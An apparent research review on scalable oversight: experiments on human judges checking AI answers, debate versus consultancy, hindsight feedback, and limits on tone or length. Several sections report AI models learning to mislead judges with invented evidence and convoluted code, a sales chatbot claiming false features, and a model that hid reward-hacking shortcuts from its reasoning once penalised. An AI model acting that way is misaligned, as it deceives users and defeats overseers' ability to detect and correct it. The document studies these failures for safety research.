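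Bridgers's team was considering several ways to present the assistant's findings. It could leave out the verdict and show only the evidence, show all the search results or only the cited ones, give reasons for different verdicts, or change the kind of help depending on the model's confidence. More informative presentations may also be more leading. Bridgers had no results yet on which works best.

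### Questioning a model that is usually right

AISI's list of open problems includes whether questioning a strong model helps people tell if it is right, and which questions work best. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people checked a model they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. They gave a first guess, questioned a GPT-3.5 model freely and then answered again. The researchers had chosen each person's questions so that the model, when asked directly, had got exactly three of the four right. Participants were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after the conversation, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's original answers.

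Before the conversation, half of the participants, chosen at random, also read arguments the model had written, one for each of the two answers. Considering the opposite view is a standard remedy for confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe.

| | Conversation only | Both arguments, then conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 69% | 73% |
| Average shift towards the model's answer (log-odds) | 1.60 | 1.07 |
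| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

A shift of 1.60 would take someone from 50% to 83% confidence in the model's answer, and a shift of 1.07 would take them to 74%, so the arguments reduced deference. Participants who read them were significantly more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but not overall. Their stated probabilities had worse Brier scores, probably because the other group trusted the model more and it was usually right.

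The arguments may have helped people tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, or may just have made them less inclined to agree with it. The published figures allow a rough check. Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. Overall accuracy was 71%, so they must have been right on about 82% of the other questions. Participants therefore sided with the model about 82% of the time when it was right and 62.5% of the time when it was wrong, which gives a sensitivity (*d*′) of only about 0.6.

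Now suppose an intervention makes people less inclined to agree with the model but no better at telling when it is right, so that they side with it 73% of the time when it is right and 51% when it is wrong. They catch more of its errors, but their overall accuracy falls from 71% to 67%, because the model is right three times as often as it is wrong. In the experiment, the group that read both arguments scored four points higher than the other group, and Recchia and colleagues saw no matching loss on the questions where the model was right. This suggests that the arguments helped people tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

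This evidence is weak, though, because the four-point difference could be chance and the gain on the model's errors comes from an analysis the researchers hadn't planned. Their planned test found no sign that the arguments reduced the shift towards the model more when it was wrong than when it was right (*p* = .48). In earlier experiments by Kenton and colleagues (2024) with AI judges, opposing arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong but lowered it when the model was right. Simply making judges less inclined to agree with the model would produce the same pattern.

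Human judgment can still be useful when it is less accurate than the model. Someone who always agrees with the model scores 75% but gives a developer no information about which answers to reward. The participants accepted 62.5% of the wrong answers and rejected about 18% of the right ones. By the formula for right-or-wrong grading, about a fifth of the learning signal would survive if these mistakes were random, but mistakes that come from deference are unlikely to be random.

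Some of the participants' successes also depended on the model's weaknesses. In 20 of the 72 cases where they overruled the model's original answer, it had switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In 40 others, participants mostly caught it contradicting itself or pieced together the answer by questioning it in several ways. They would succeed less often with a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently.

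Recchia and colleagues also told half of the participants that they could earn £6 if their way of questioning the model proved useful. The researchers had a model imitate each person's strategy on 72 new questions, and the strategy had to raise the model's score by at least 10 percentage points. Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on accuracy or deference. However, the incentive was strange because it rewarded people for having a strategy that a model could copy, not for answering correctly. Nobody won the bonus. The closest participant raised the model's score from 75% to 84.9% through long exchanges, which seem to have worked by making the model reconsider.

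Reasoning tests did little to predict who would do well. Accuracy correlated weakly with numeracy (*r* = 0.25) and with skill at syllogisms (*r* = 0.15), but not significantly with the two other tests, one of which measured how well people resist tempting wrong answers. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in accuracy between people, so screening on numeracy would have improved this panel only slightly. But with four questions per person, the accuracy scores were noisy, which weakens any measured correlation.

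### Research that confirms the model's answer

People might defer less if they had time and independent sources. For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read a GPT-4 answer with its reasoning and updated their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without chatbots, before giving a final answer. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received, with each GPT-4 answer, six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check that answer.

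The group with these research questions was right 73% of the time and the group without them 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither group was more accurate than the model. Both groups became more confident in the model's answer after the online research, even on questions the model got wrong.

Participants' explanations suggest how this happened. Many looked for something that contradicted the model, found nothing, and took this as confirmation. One of them, who was wrong, wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Finding no contradiction is good evidence for the model's answer only if the participant would probably have found one had it existed, and a layperson searching for 20 minutes on a specialist question often wouldn't.

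The research questions could have directed people to the contradictions, but most were poor. For the twelve answers that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its questions would lead a layperson towards the right answer, and only 55% of those it had marked as high priority. A model that can't locate its own mistake is unlikely to direct a judge to it. Participants who had the research questions moved less towards the model's answer when it was right, but just as much when it was wrong, so the questions seem to have lowered their trust only in correct answers.

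The first 67 people to finish did significantly worse with the research questions than without them (72% against 74%). The remaining 39 did about equally well either way. The researchers had offered this second wave $15 for each correct answer and more freedom over how long to spend. That may explain the difference, but the wave was also small.

Recchia and colleagues interpret the rising confidence as confirmation bias. That is plausible, but they didn't randomly assign anyone to do the same research without seeing the model's answer. Some questions may have misled both GPT-4 and anyone who searched the web. In that case, even an unbiased participant would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

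Ten people recruited separately did the research with no AI help and averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. We would expect this pattern if the model's answers pulled people towards the same verdicts, helping the weakest researchers and holding back the best. The group was small and recruited separately, so it can't establish this, but such an effect would be a serious problem for a developer who planned to pool people's judgments.

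The researchers say that their null results apply to these simple forms of help and are only weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. They didn't test debates over several rounds, for example, and expert judges might defer less.

### When people add something to the model

An influential experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) had seemed more encouraging. People who talked with a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found a simpler possible explanation for the results on one of the two sets of questions, a broad exam of factual knowledge.

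People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the others, while a model is right 70% of the time, both on the questions the judge knows and on those they don't. Each scores 70% alone. Together they score 40% + 0.7 × 60% = 82%, even if the judge doesn't notice any mistakes in the model's reasoning. This advantage disappears once the model knows everything the judge knows.

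The transcripts fit this explanation. People sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they answered correctly and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and did best when they sent none. A second dataset, with a stronger model, showed the same pattern. But people presumably talk longer about questions they find hard, so the correlation doesn't show that cross-examination was useless. In the other set of questions, about stories too long to read in the time allowed, conversation length had no clear relation to accuracy. People couldn't already have known those answers, so the improvement there needs another explanation.

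A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which Recchia and colleagues summarise, supports the same conclusion. Across 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. Teams lost accuracy on decisions, which make up a judge's work, but gained on creating content. The overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023.

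Beating the better of the two, the human or the AI alone, is a demanding test, and a team can fail it while still doing better than people alone. The test also doesn't quite suit oversight, because a developer who already trusted the AI's answers wouldn't need a judge. The judge is there to catch AI errors that would otherwise go unnoticed, and measuring this again means looking separately at the cases where the AI is wrong.

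### Debate over a hidden text

In most of these arrangements, judges get their information mainly from the system they are checking. Debate adds an opponent who has a reason to expose that system's mistakes. Experiments usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate and consultancy with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters, many from New York University's debate team, could read the story, but the judges could not. Judges could question the debaters and chose when to stop, though each extra round slightly lowered their score. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (*p* = .04). When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the figures were 78% and 80%, so debate had no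 advantage.

Debaters could quote short passages from the story, and the software highlighted them as genuine, so judges could rely on the quotes without trusting the person quoting them. But genuine quotes were not enough. Human consultants quoted more of the story per round than human debaters did, and still misled judges in 40% of the sessions in which they argued for the wrong answer. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage.

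In 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 38%, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could rebut the other. These categories overlap. Better debaters might reduce the first kind of failure, but they would also be better at arguing for the wrong answer. A rule requiring at least two rounds would prevent the third.

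In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI models debate similar questions. A tool checked each of the debaters' quotes against the story and marked it as verified only if the words matched exactly. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotes. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy.

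Khan and colleagues also made the advisers more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and choosing the one a model rated most convincing. AI judges reached more accurate verdicts when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate ones when consultants were more persuasive. The debate result is encouraging, because optimisation pressure would also make advisers more persuasive. But choosing among 16 drafts applies far less pressure than training does, and the researchers didn't repeat this comparison with human judges.

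They also kept only 21 of their 30 human judges after a trial phase that screened them on their explanations and their agreement with each other. This avoided using the right answers to choose judges, but screening by agreement can remove people who resist a shared error. The 88% may therefore be hard to reproduce with another panel.

Verified quotes remove one kind of systematic error, because exact matching doesn't depend on what a judge finds convincing. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified quotes. Without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and a judge who hadn't read the real one couldn't tell. Scientific questions have no single text to quote. A debater can quote a real study that later work has refuted, and much of what a model has learned may have no source that a tool can check.

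Comparing debate with consultancy also favours debate. Researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always defers to it is right 50% of the time. A deployed model would usually argue for its own best answer, so deferring to it could work quite well. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with a scalable oversight method than by simply consulting a modern frontier model that argues for its own answer.

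### Judges who already hold a view

The debates in the experiment by Michael and colleagues were about the plots of obscure science-fiction stories, on which few people have strong opinions. Judges started 91% of the debates with between 45% and 55% confidence in either answer. Shared errors are more likely on subjects where judges already have opinions.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge factual claims before and after a debate or a consultation with GPT-4o. Judges could question the AI advisers, which had scientific sources to cite.

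| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Its advantage over consultancy was much larger for the mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for the skeptics (4.7 points, not statistically significant), but only because the consultant made the mainstream judges less accurate. When the consultant argued against a judge's correct initial answer, 40% of the mainstream judges kept it, compared with 61% of the skeptics. Perhaps people who trust scientific authority are also quicker to trust an AI that cites studies.

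Most of debate's advantage came from helping judges keep answers that were already correct. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates and 23% of consultancies. Debate was not clearly better at correcting mistakes. Among judges who started out at least 70% confident in a wrong answer, debate corrected 33% and the consultant 42%, a difference that could be due to chance. If a whole panel confidently holds the same false belief, debate may therefore leave most of its members wrong.

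*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial with 507 people and with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debaters. The researchers chose ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, and balanced the groups so that about half of the people in each started with a false general belief. For example, someone who believed that supersonic airliners never existed would judge a debate about American policy in the 1970s, in which the false side described exploratory research and the true side described restrictions on an existing market.

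Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (*p* = .028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultation. The 16-point rise probably overstates the effect, because the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing and might have improved somewhat even if people had simply guessed again. With about 90 people in the group, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The case for debate is stronger when this group is combined with the people who read a debate before discussing it with others, since together they were right 61.3% of the time.

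After the debate, the researchers also asked people about a different claim on the same subject, to see whether the correction had spread. Accuracy was 58.4%, almost the same as on the debated claim, and again not significantly above chance. Judges' confidence was informative but not well calibrated. In the combined group, those who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time.

These scores are far below the 88% in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but one likely reason for the gap is that these debaters had no source text or verified quotes, so judges had to choose between two fluent accounts of an unfamiliar subject. Debate did not reliably help AI judges either. It significantly improved one of the five large models tested without an induced belief, GPT-5.2, and left the others about the same or worse.

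Debaters can also exploit how people read arguments. In the detective-story debates by Liu and colleagues, rhetorical changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side. Earlier experiments with human debaters, which AISI describes, found that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments with well-hidden flaws that couldn't be found. Cross-examination is one proposed remedy for ambiguity. A debater may question a copy of the opponent saved at an earlier point in the debate, so the copy's answers can't be tailored to later arguments. This is hard to test with human debaters, who can't be restored to an earlier state of mind, and Michael and colleagues didn't use it.

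None of these trials with human judges trained AI debaters to win. Experiments with AI judges, cited by Carro and colleagues, had mixed results. In one from 2026, training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another, training by debate led to less exploitation of this kind than ordinary training on AI feedback. Human judges might be easier or harder to exploit than AI judges. A trial that measured human judges' accuracy throughout such training would be much more informative than another trial with fixed debaters.

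### Judging after the consequences

People also misjudge AI outputs because they have to predict the consequences. A shopper who has just received cheerful advice may give it five stars, then find that the television lacks the feature they wanted. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RLHS*, propose hindsight feedback, in which judges see the actual or simulated consequences before giving a rating.

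The two kinds of rating estimate different things:

immediate rating ≈ expected benefit, given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight rating ≈ expected benefit, given what the simulator predicts will happen

Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the shopper, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. None of the televisions in the shop is suitable. An honest assistant says so, and the shopper leaves with 0. A dishonest one persuades the shopper that a certain model has a 90% chance of being suitable. The shopper now expects the purchase to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and so would immediately rate the dishonest assistant higher. If the shopper instead gives the rating after the simulation shows the television failing to meet the requirement, the dishonest assistant gets −1 and the honest one gets 0.

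The assistant can influence the first rating by changing what the user believes. It can't influence the simulator's prediction this way if the simulator sees only the user's choice and not the sales talk. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even when the simulator is a copy of the assistant and makes mistakes, because those mistakes don't depend on how persuasively the assistant talks.

They trained chatbots to advise simulated customers, using one kind of feedback or the other. With immediate feedback, the customers' satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell, and the chatbot learned to claim features that products didn't have. In a later test, 200 people each shopped with the help of one of the two chatbots, with the following outcomes.

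| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally right after the conversation. Learning the outcome revealed the difference between them, so hindsight seems to remove a systematic error.

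However, the feedback used in training came from a language model playing a customer, not from people. In the human test, participants made better choices with the resulting chatbot, and their ratings of the other chatbot fell once they knew the outcome. The test doesn't show that training on ratings from real people would work equally well.

Hindsight was also unusually easy to use in the simulated shop, because each product either had the required feature or didn't, and the simulation could show which. The consequences of advice about a career or a medical treatment take years to appear and depend on much besides the advice, so a judge who sees one good outcome may credit the assistant for luck. That error is mostly random and would average out over many simulated outcomes, but an error in the simulator itself would not. If the simulator overestimates how well a treatment works, every judge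 who sees its predictions will approve of recommending that treatment, and an assistant trained on them will learn to recommend it.

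## Restricting what the model may show the judge

A confident tone or extra length can mislead judges whether or not they have help. A developer who knows about such a feature can change the model's output instead of changing the judge, by banning the feature, making it equal in all the answers a judge compares, or penalizing it in the reward. If this works, misleading the judge with that feature no longer increases the model's reward, and training stops encouraging it.

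In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell ask whether developers can limit debaters to styles that people judge well. They suggest that people may judge calm, factual statements better than emotional ones, but that the opposite could be true. Developers could impose these limits on the debaters directly or tell judges to penalise debaters who depart from a set format.

Irving and Askell also built a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is, while the judge sees only their words and the rectangles they draw. At the end, each player may reveal one pixel, the only part of the debate that cannot be a lie. In informal play, the honest player usually won by drawing the liar into disagreements about smaller and smaller regions until a single pixel could settle the argument. Irving and Askell put little weight on this result because people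 have weaknesses that an AI debater would lack. For example, a judge could expose a human liar by asking both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds.

### What a restriction does to the reward

Suppose a judge's score for an answer is

score = *q* + *bx*

where *q* is the answer's true quality, *x* is the amount of some misleading feature, and *b* is the number of undeserved points that each unit of it earns. If every answer has the same *x*, the feature can't affect which one wins. If the developer charges *c* points per unit, the score becomes *q* + (*b* − *c*)*x*. Too small a charge leaves some reward for the feature, and too large a charge rewards avoiding it. If the developer can assign *x* at random, the feature adds noise instead of bias.

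All three measures leave other misleading features unrestricted. Suppose a confident tone earns a model 10 undeserved points and an invented statistic earns 8, but the two together earn no more than the tone alone. An invented statistic then adds nothing to the model's score until the developer bans the tone. The ban lowers the reward for misleading judges only from 10 points to 8, and judges then see false evidence instead of an overconfident style.

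### Tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how tone affects judges. They gave five language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The researchers also checked some answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Instructed tone | Answers that crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Answers that the researchers marked as factually wrong |
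|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. They reported about one error for every eleven the researchers found in those answers, compared with more than one for every two in the cautious answers. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per tone, so their error rates are imprecise, and they concede their labels aren't strictly unbiased. But the gap for assertive answers is too large for a few disputed cases to explain.

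It isn't obvious in advance which features will mislead people. Hosking and colleagues expected complex language to make answers seem more accurate too, but the crowdworkers reported similar error rates for simple and complex answers (5.1% and 4.4%). The researchers themselves found fewer errors in the complex answers.

Telling judges to ignore style may not be enough. The instructions asked the crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google and to judge each kind of error separately. Yet in a related experiment, crowdworkers reported more factual errors in answers that researchers had deliberately paired with the wrong question, even though a statement's truth doesn't depend on the question. They seem to have let their general impression of the answer affect their other judgments.

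Restricting tone has drawbacks, though. The instruction to be cautious raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the cautious answers got the lowest ratings for overall quality. They may have contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. If a model sounds hesitant mainly when it is likely to be wrong, requiring a uniform tone also removes a clue judges could use. A better rule would require confidence that matches accuracy, which a developer can check on questions with trusted answers.

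Quality doesn't seem to require assertiveness. At the same level of rated quality, Command 52B sounded less assertive than Llama 2 13B. Because Llama 2 was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, Hosking and colleagues take this difference as preliminary evidence that such training raises assertiveness more than quality. But the two models differed in many other ways. And because the experiment changed tone through instructions, it doesn't show whether judges would stay accurate if a developer banned an assertive tone and then trained the model to get high ratings from them.

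### Length and formatting

Developers can adjust for length statistically instead of limiting it. When judges compare answers from models A and B, the developer fits

log-odds of preferring A = (*u*_A − *u*_B) + *γ* × (length of A − length of B)

where *u* is each model's strength and *γ* is the pull of extra length. The developer then ranks the models by *u* alone, which estimates how they would compare if their answers were equally long. If A wins 60% of comparisons, its log-odds are about 0.41. If its answers are 200 words longer than B's and each extra 100 words adds 0.2, length accounts for 0.40 of this, and the two models are about equally good. Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between anonymous answers, publishes rankings adjusted for length and for formatting such as headings and lists.

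This adjustment assumes that longer answers get extra votes without being better. If an answer is longer because it includes a step that the other one leaves out, the adjustment penalizes it for being thorough. Hosking and colleagues also found that people preferred longer answers only up to the point where repetition became a problem, so a single value of *γ* would be wrong for very short or very long answers.

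Adjusting a published ranking doesn't change what a model learns either, unless the developer makes the same adjustment to the reward. Even then, the model can learn other ways to please judges. The adjustment works best for comparing finished models that nobody has trained to exploit it.

A word limit removes the need to estimate *γ*, but a model may respond by making its answer too dense for a judge to follow. This may have happened by accident in an experiment, described below, on misleading programs.

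### The order of answers

People may prefer whichever answer they see first. Suppose being shown first adds 10 points to an answer's lead. If the developer always shows model A first, A gets 10 undeserved points however many judges take part. If a coin toss decides the order, A gains 10 points in about half of the comparisons and loses 10 in the rest. The effect then averages zero and adds 100 to the variance of each comparison. Over 400 comparisons, it contributes a standard error of 10/√400 = 0.5 points. Showing every pair equally often in both orders removes this noise too, if the order effect is the same for all pairs.

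A developer can balance the order without knowing whether it biases the judge or in which direction. The model can't undo this because it doesn't choose the order. Liu and colleagues didn't balance the order within each of their detective stories.

Balancing the speaking order doesn't remove the bias if speaking first helps dishonest debaters more than honest ones. If speaking first gives a dishonest debater 12 points and an honest one 4, the dishonest side still has an average advantage of 4 points across the two orders. Even when the errors do cancel, they cancel only across many verdicts, so balancing doesn't help a developer who relies on a single one.

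### When training makes wrong answers convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to mislead judges. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the passage questions, the reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena in the general condition and on judgments of arguments about similar passages in the task-specific condition. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, which stood in for the few simple tests that people tend to write. People then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each passage question or ten minutes for each program.

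| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Judges' error rate | Share of wrong outputs that judges approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Judges' approval rose although the answers were hardly more accurate. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs had a more tangled structure, so judges relied on running tests, and the programs often passed every test the judges wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but the judge approved only the trained model's.

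*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) later found serious problems with the training. The software had cut the passages so short that, by an AI model's estimate, 86 to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from them. The reward model wasn't given the passages. The trained model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so sounding convincing was almost the only way to get more reward.

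Chandna and colleagues repeated the training in the general condition with a newer language model, full passages for both models, and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy hardly rose above chance. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, which suggests the original result depended partly on the model or instructions.

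Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate, because real judges don't have time to read everything either. That is a reasonable argument for using a poorly informed judge, but it doesn't explain why the model writing the answers should lack the passage. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three conditions and didn't repeat the human study. The original results therefore show that this kind of training can make people worse at judging a model, but they are poor estimates of how often normal training does so.

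In the programming experiment, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens (short pieces of text). Chandna and colleagues suspect that the token limit encouraged dense code that people found hard to check. They didn't test this, but the possibility is a good reason to measure how well judges perform under a length limit before training with one.

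In the rerun, accuracy improved without any restriction on style. The model had the information it needed to answer correctly, and the reward could favour correct answers. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, accuracy also rose, and the model's remaining errors misled people far less often.

### Answers that a weaker checker can verify

A more ambitious restriction is to reward only answers that a weaker system can check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) tried this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a small model, the verifier, on problems with known answers to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, wrote solutions in either a helpful or a sneaky role. It earned reward for solutions that the verifier rated highly, but these had to be correct in the helpful role and incorrect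 in the sneaky role. The researchers then trained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

As training went on, people with limited time became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although no human judged solutions during training. Training only for correct answers made solutions harder to check, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes. But the helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone. Later work proposes avoiding this loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check.

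The training also made the sneaky solutions harder for people to catch, so the method produces a model that is better at fooling people as well as a helpful one that gives clear explanations. It depends on the developer deploying the helpful one.

In the helpful role, the model gets no reward for a wrong solution, however convincing, because solutions are checked against an answer key. Developers have no such key for open research questions or for judging whether a new model is safe. Training on checkable problems might teach a model to write verifiable answers elsewhere, but results on school mathematics are little evidence of this. The method also depends on the small verifier making errors on the same kinds of arguments as people do. If a type of argument misleads people but not the verifier, the training may not make human judgments of it more reliable.

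### Deception and its visible signs

A restriction can remove the signs of deception that judges notice without removing the deception. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example from Google. A penalty for taking shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in a test instead of solving the problem, had accidentally also covered a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

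Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, states that features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common during training. Together, these figures imply that for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. This estimate is rough because the 26% comes from indirect signs. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen them fall from 89 to about 80 and thought the problem was shrinking.

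In a similar run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The quoted passage doesn't give the number of shortcuts in that second run, so it doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% rise. The run was small and not part of any released model. Still, a human judge who marks down suspicious reasoning would give the model the same incentive to leave it out.

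A larger penalty for mentioning a shortcut may not stop a model from taking it. Suppose honest work scores 0 points and a shortcut scores 5. Mentioning the shortcut brings a penalty of 8 points, while leaving out the mention lowers the score by 1 point because the model reasons slightly less well. The model then scores 5 − 8 = −3 if it mentions the shortcut and 5 − 1 = 4 if it hides it. Raising the penalty to 80 points lowers the first score but leaves the second at 4. The developer has to reduce the shortcut's 5-point advantage, by building a test that the shortcut can't pass, or make the shortcut harder to hide.

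The same reasoning applies to restrictions on tone. If a developer penalises phrases such as "studies clearly show", a model can either stop making unsupported claims or reword them. Judges could complain less in both cases, so the developer needs to measure the rate of false claims on items with trusted answers to find out which has happened.

Researchers also propose giving judges the output of a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity during labelling. However, training could teach the model to evade the detector rather than to stop lying. Even without such training, a detector that works in one setting may fail in another. Wen and colleagues tried a method that had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than chance on their own models, possibly because those models often didn't represent their programs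 as wrong and so weren't lying.

### Rewarding honest self-reports

A developer can reward a model for reporting its own bad behaviour instead of penalising signs of it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version of this method. After the model answers a user, the developer asks it for a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed and reports whether it followed them. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting to a shortcut.

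In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but some of these labels were wrong. A hurried judge might well have believed them. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

The two rewards must be kept separate, because a developer who used confessions to mark down the main answers would give the model a reason to hide its mistakes again. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI researchers who compare the method to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep the reward it got for doing wrong. Developers can still use confessions to find where judges or automatic graders are failing and improve the grading of future answers.

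OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. How useful the confessions are also depends on how often the model broke its instructions. If it had done so in half of all cases, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations, compared with 44% if it had done so in only 10% of cases.

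OpenAI also trained a model with a weak AI judge that the model could exploit. The judge rated the main answers as more accurate over training, but a stronger evaluator found that they had become less accurate. The same weak judge scored the confessions, yet these became more honest, and by the end the model admitted to nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is easier than making up a story that will convince the judge. This may stop being true as models become better at making up stories.

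Most of the missed confessions came from confusion, for example when the model didn't realise that it had made a mistake. This limits the use of confessions against systematic error, because a model that shares a misconception with its judges can sincerely report that its answer is correct. Confessions help with errors that the model recognises and its judges don't, but they don't prevent those errors. OpenAI presents the results as a proof of concept from experiments on a limited scale.

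### Limiting optimisation

A developer can also train the model less hard against its judges. Unlike a rule about tone or length, this doesn't require knowing which features mislead people. In training on human feedback, developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to

original probability × e^(*β* × reward)

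where *β* is again the strength of the optimisation. Suppose 10% of the original answers have a confident tone that is unrelated to quality but adds 1 unit of reward. At *β* = 1, the tone appears in 23% of answers. At *β* = 3, it appears in 69%.

Weaker optimisation also gives up some real improvement. The table uses the earlier example, in which drafts have an average quality of 50 and one in ten gets 10 undeserved points for its confident tone. The last column shows the average quality if unbiased judges had accepted the same number of drafts.

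| Minimum score | Average true quality of accepted drafts | Average true quality with unbiased judges |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| 70 | 70.0 | 71.9 |
| 80 | 76.9 | 80.0 |

Tougher selection increases the harm from the judges' bias, but it still improves the accepted drafts. A developer who kept the minimum score at 60 to avoid the confident tone would lose much more quality than the tone takes away. A limit makes sense when the system can no longer produce better answers but can still produce more persuasive ones, or when persuasive features make the answers worse. Wen and colleagues' models seem to have been in the first situation, because they usually lacked the information to answer correctly.

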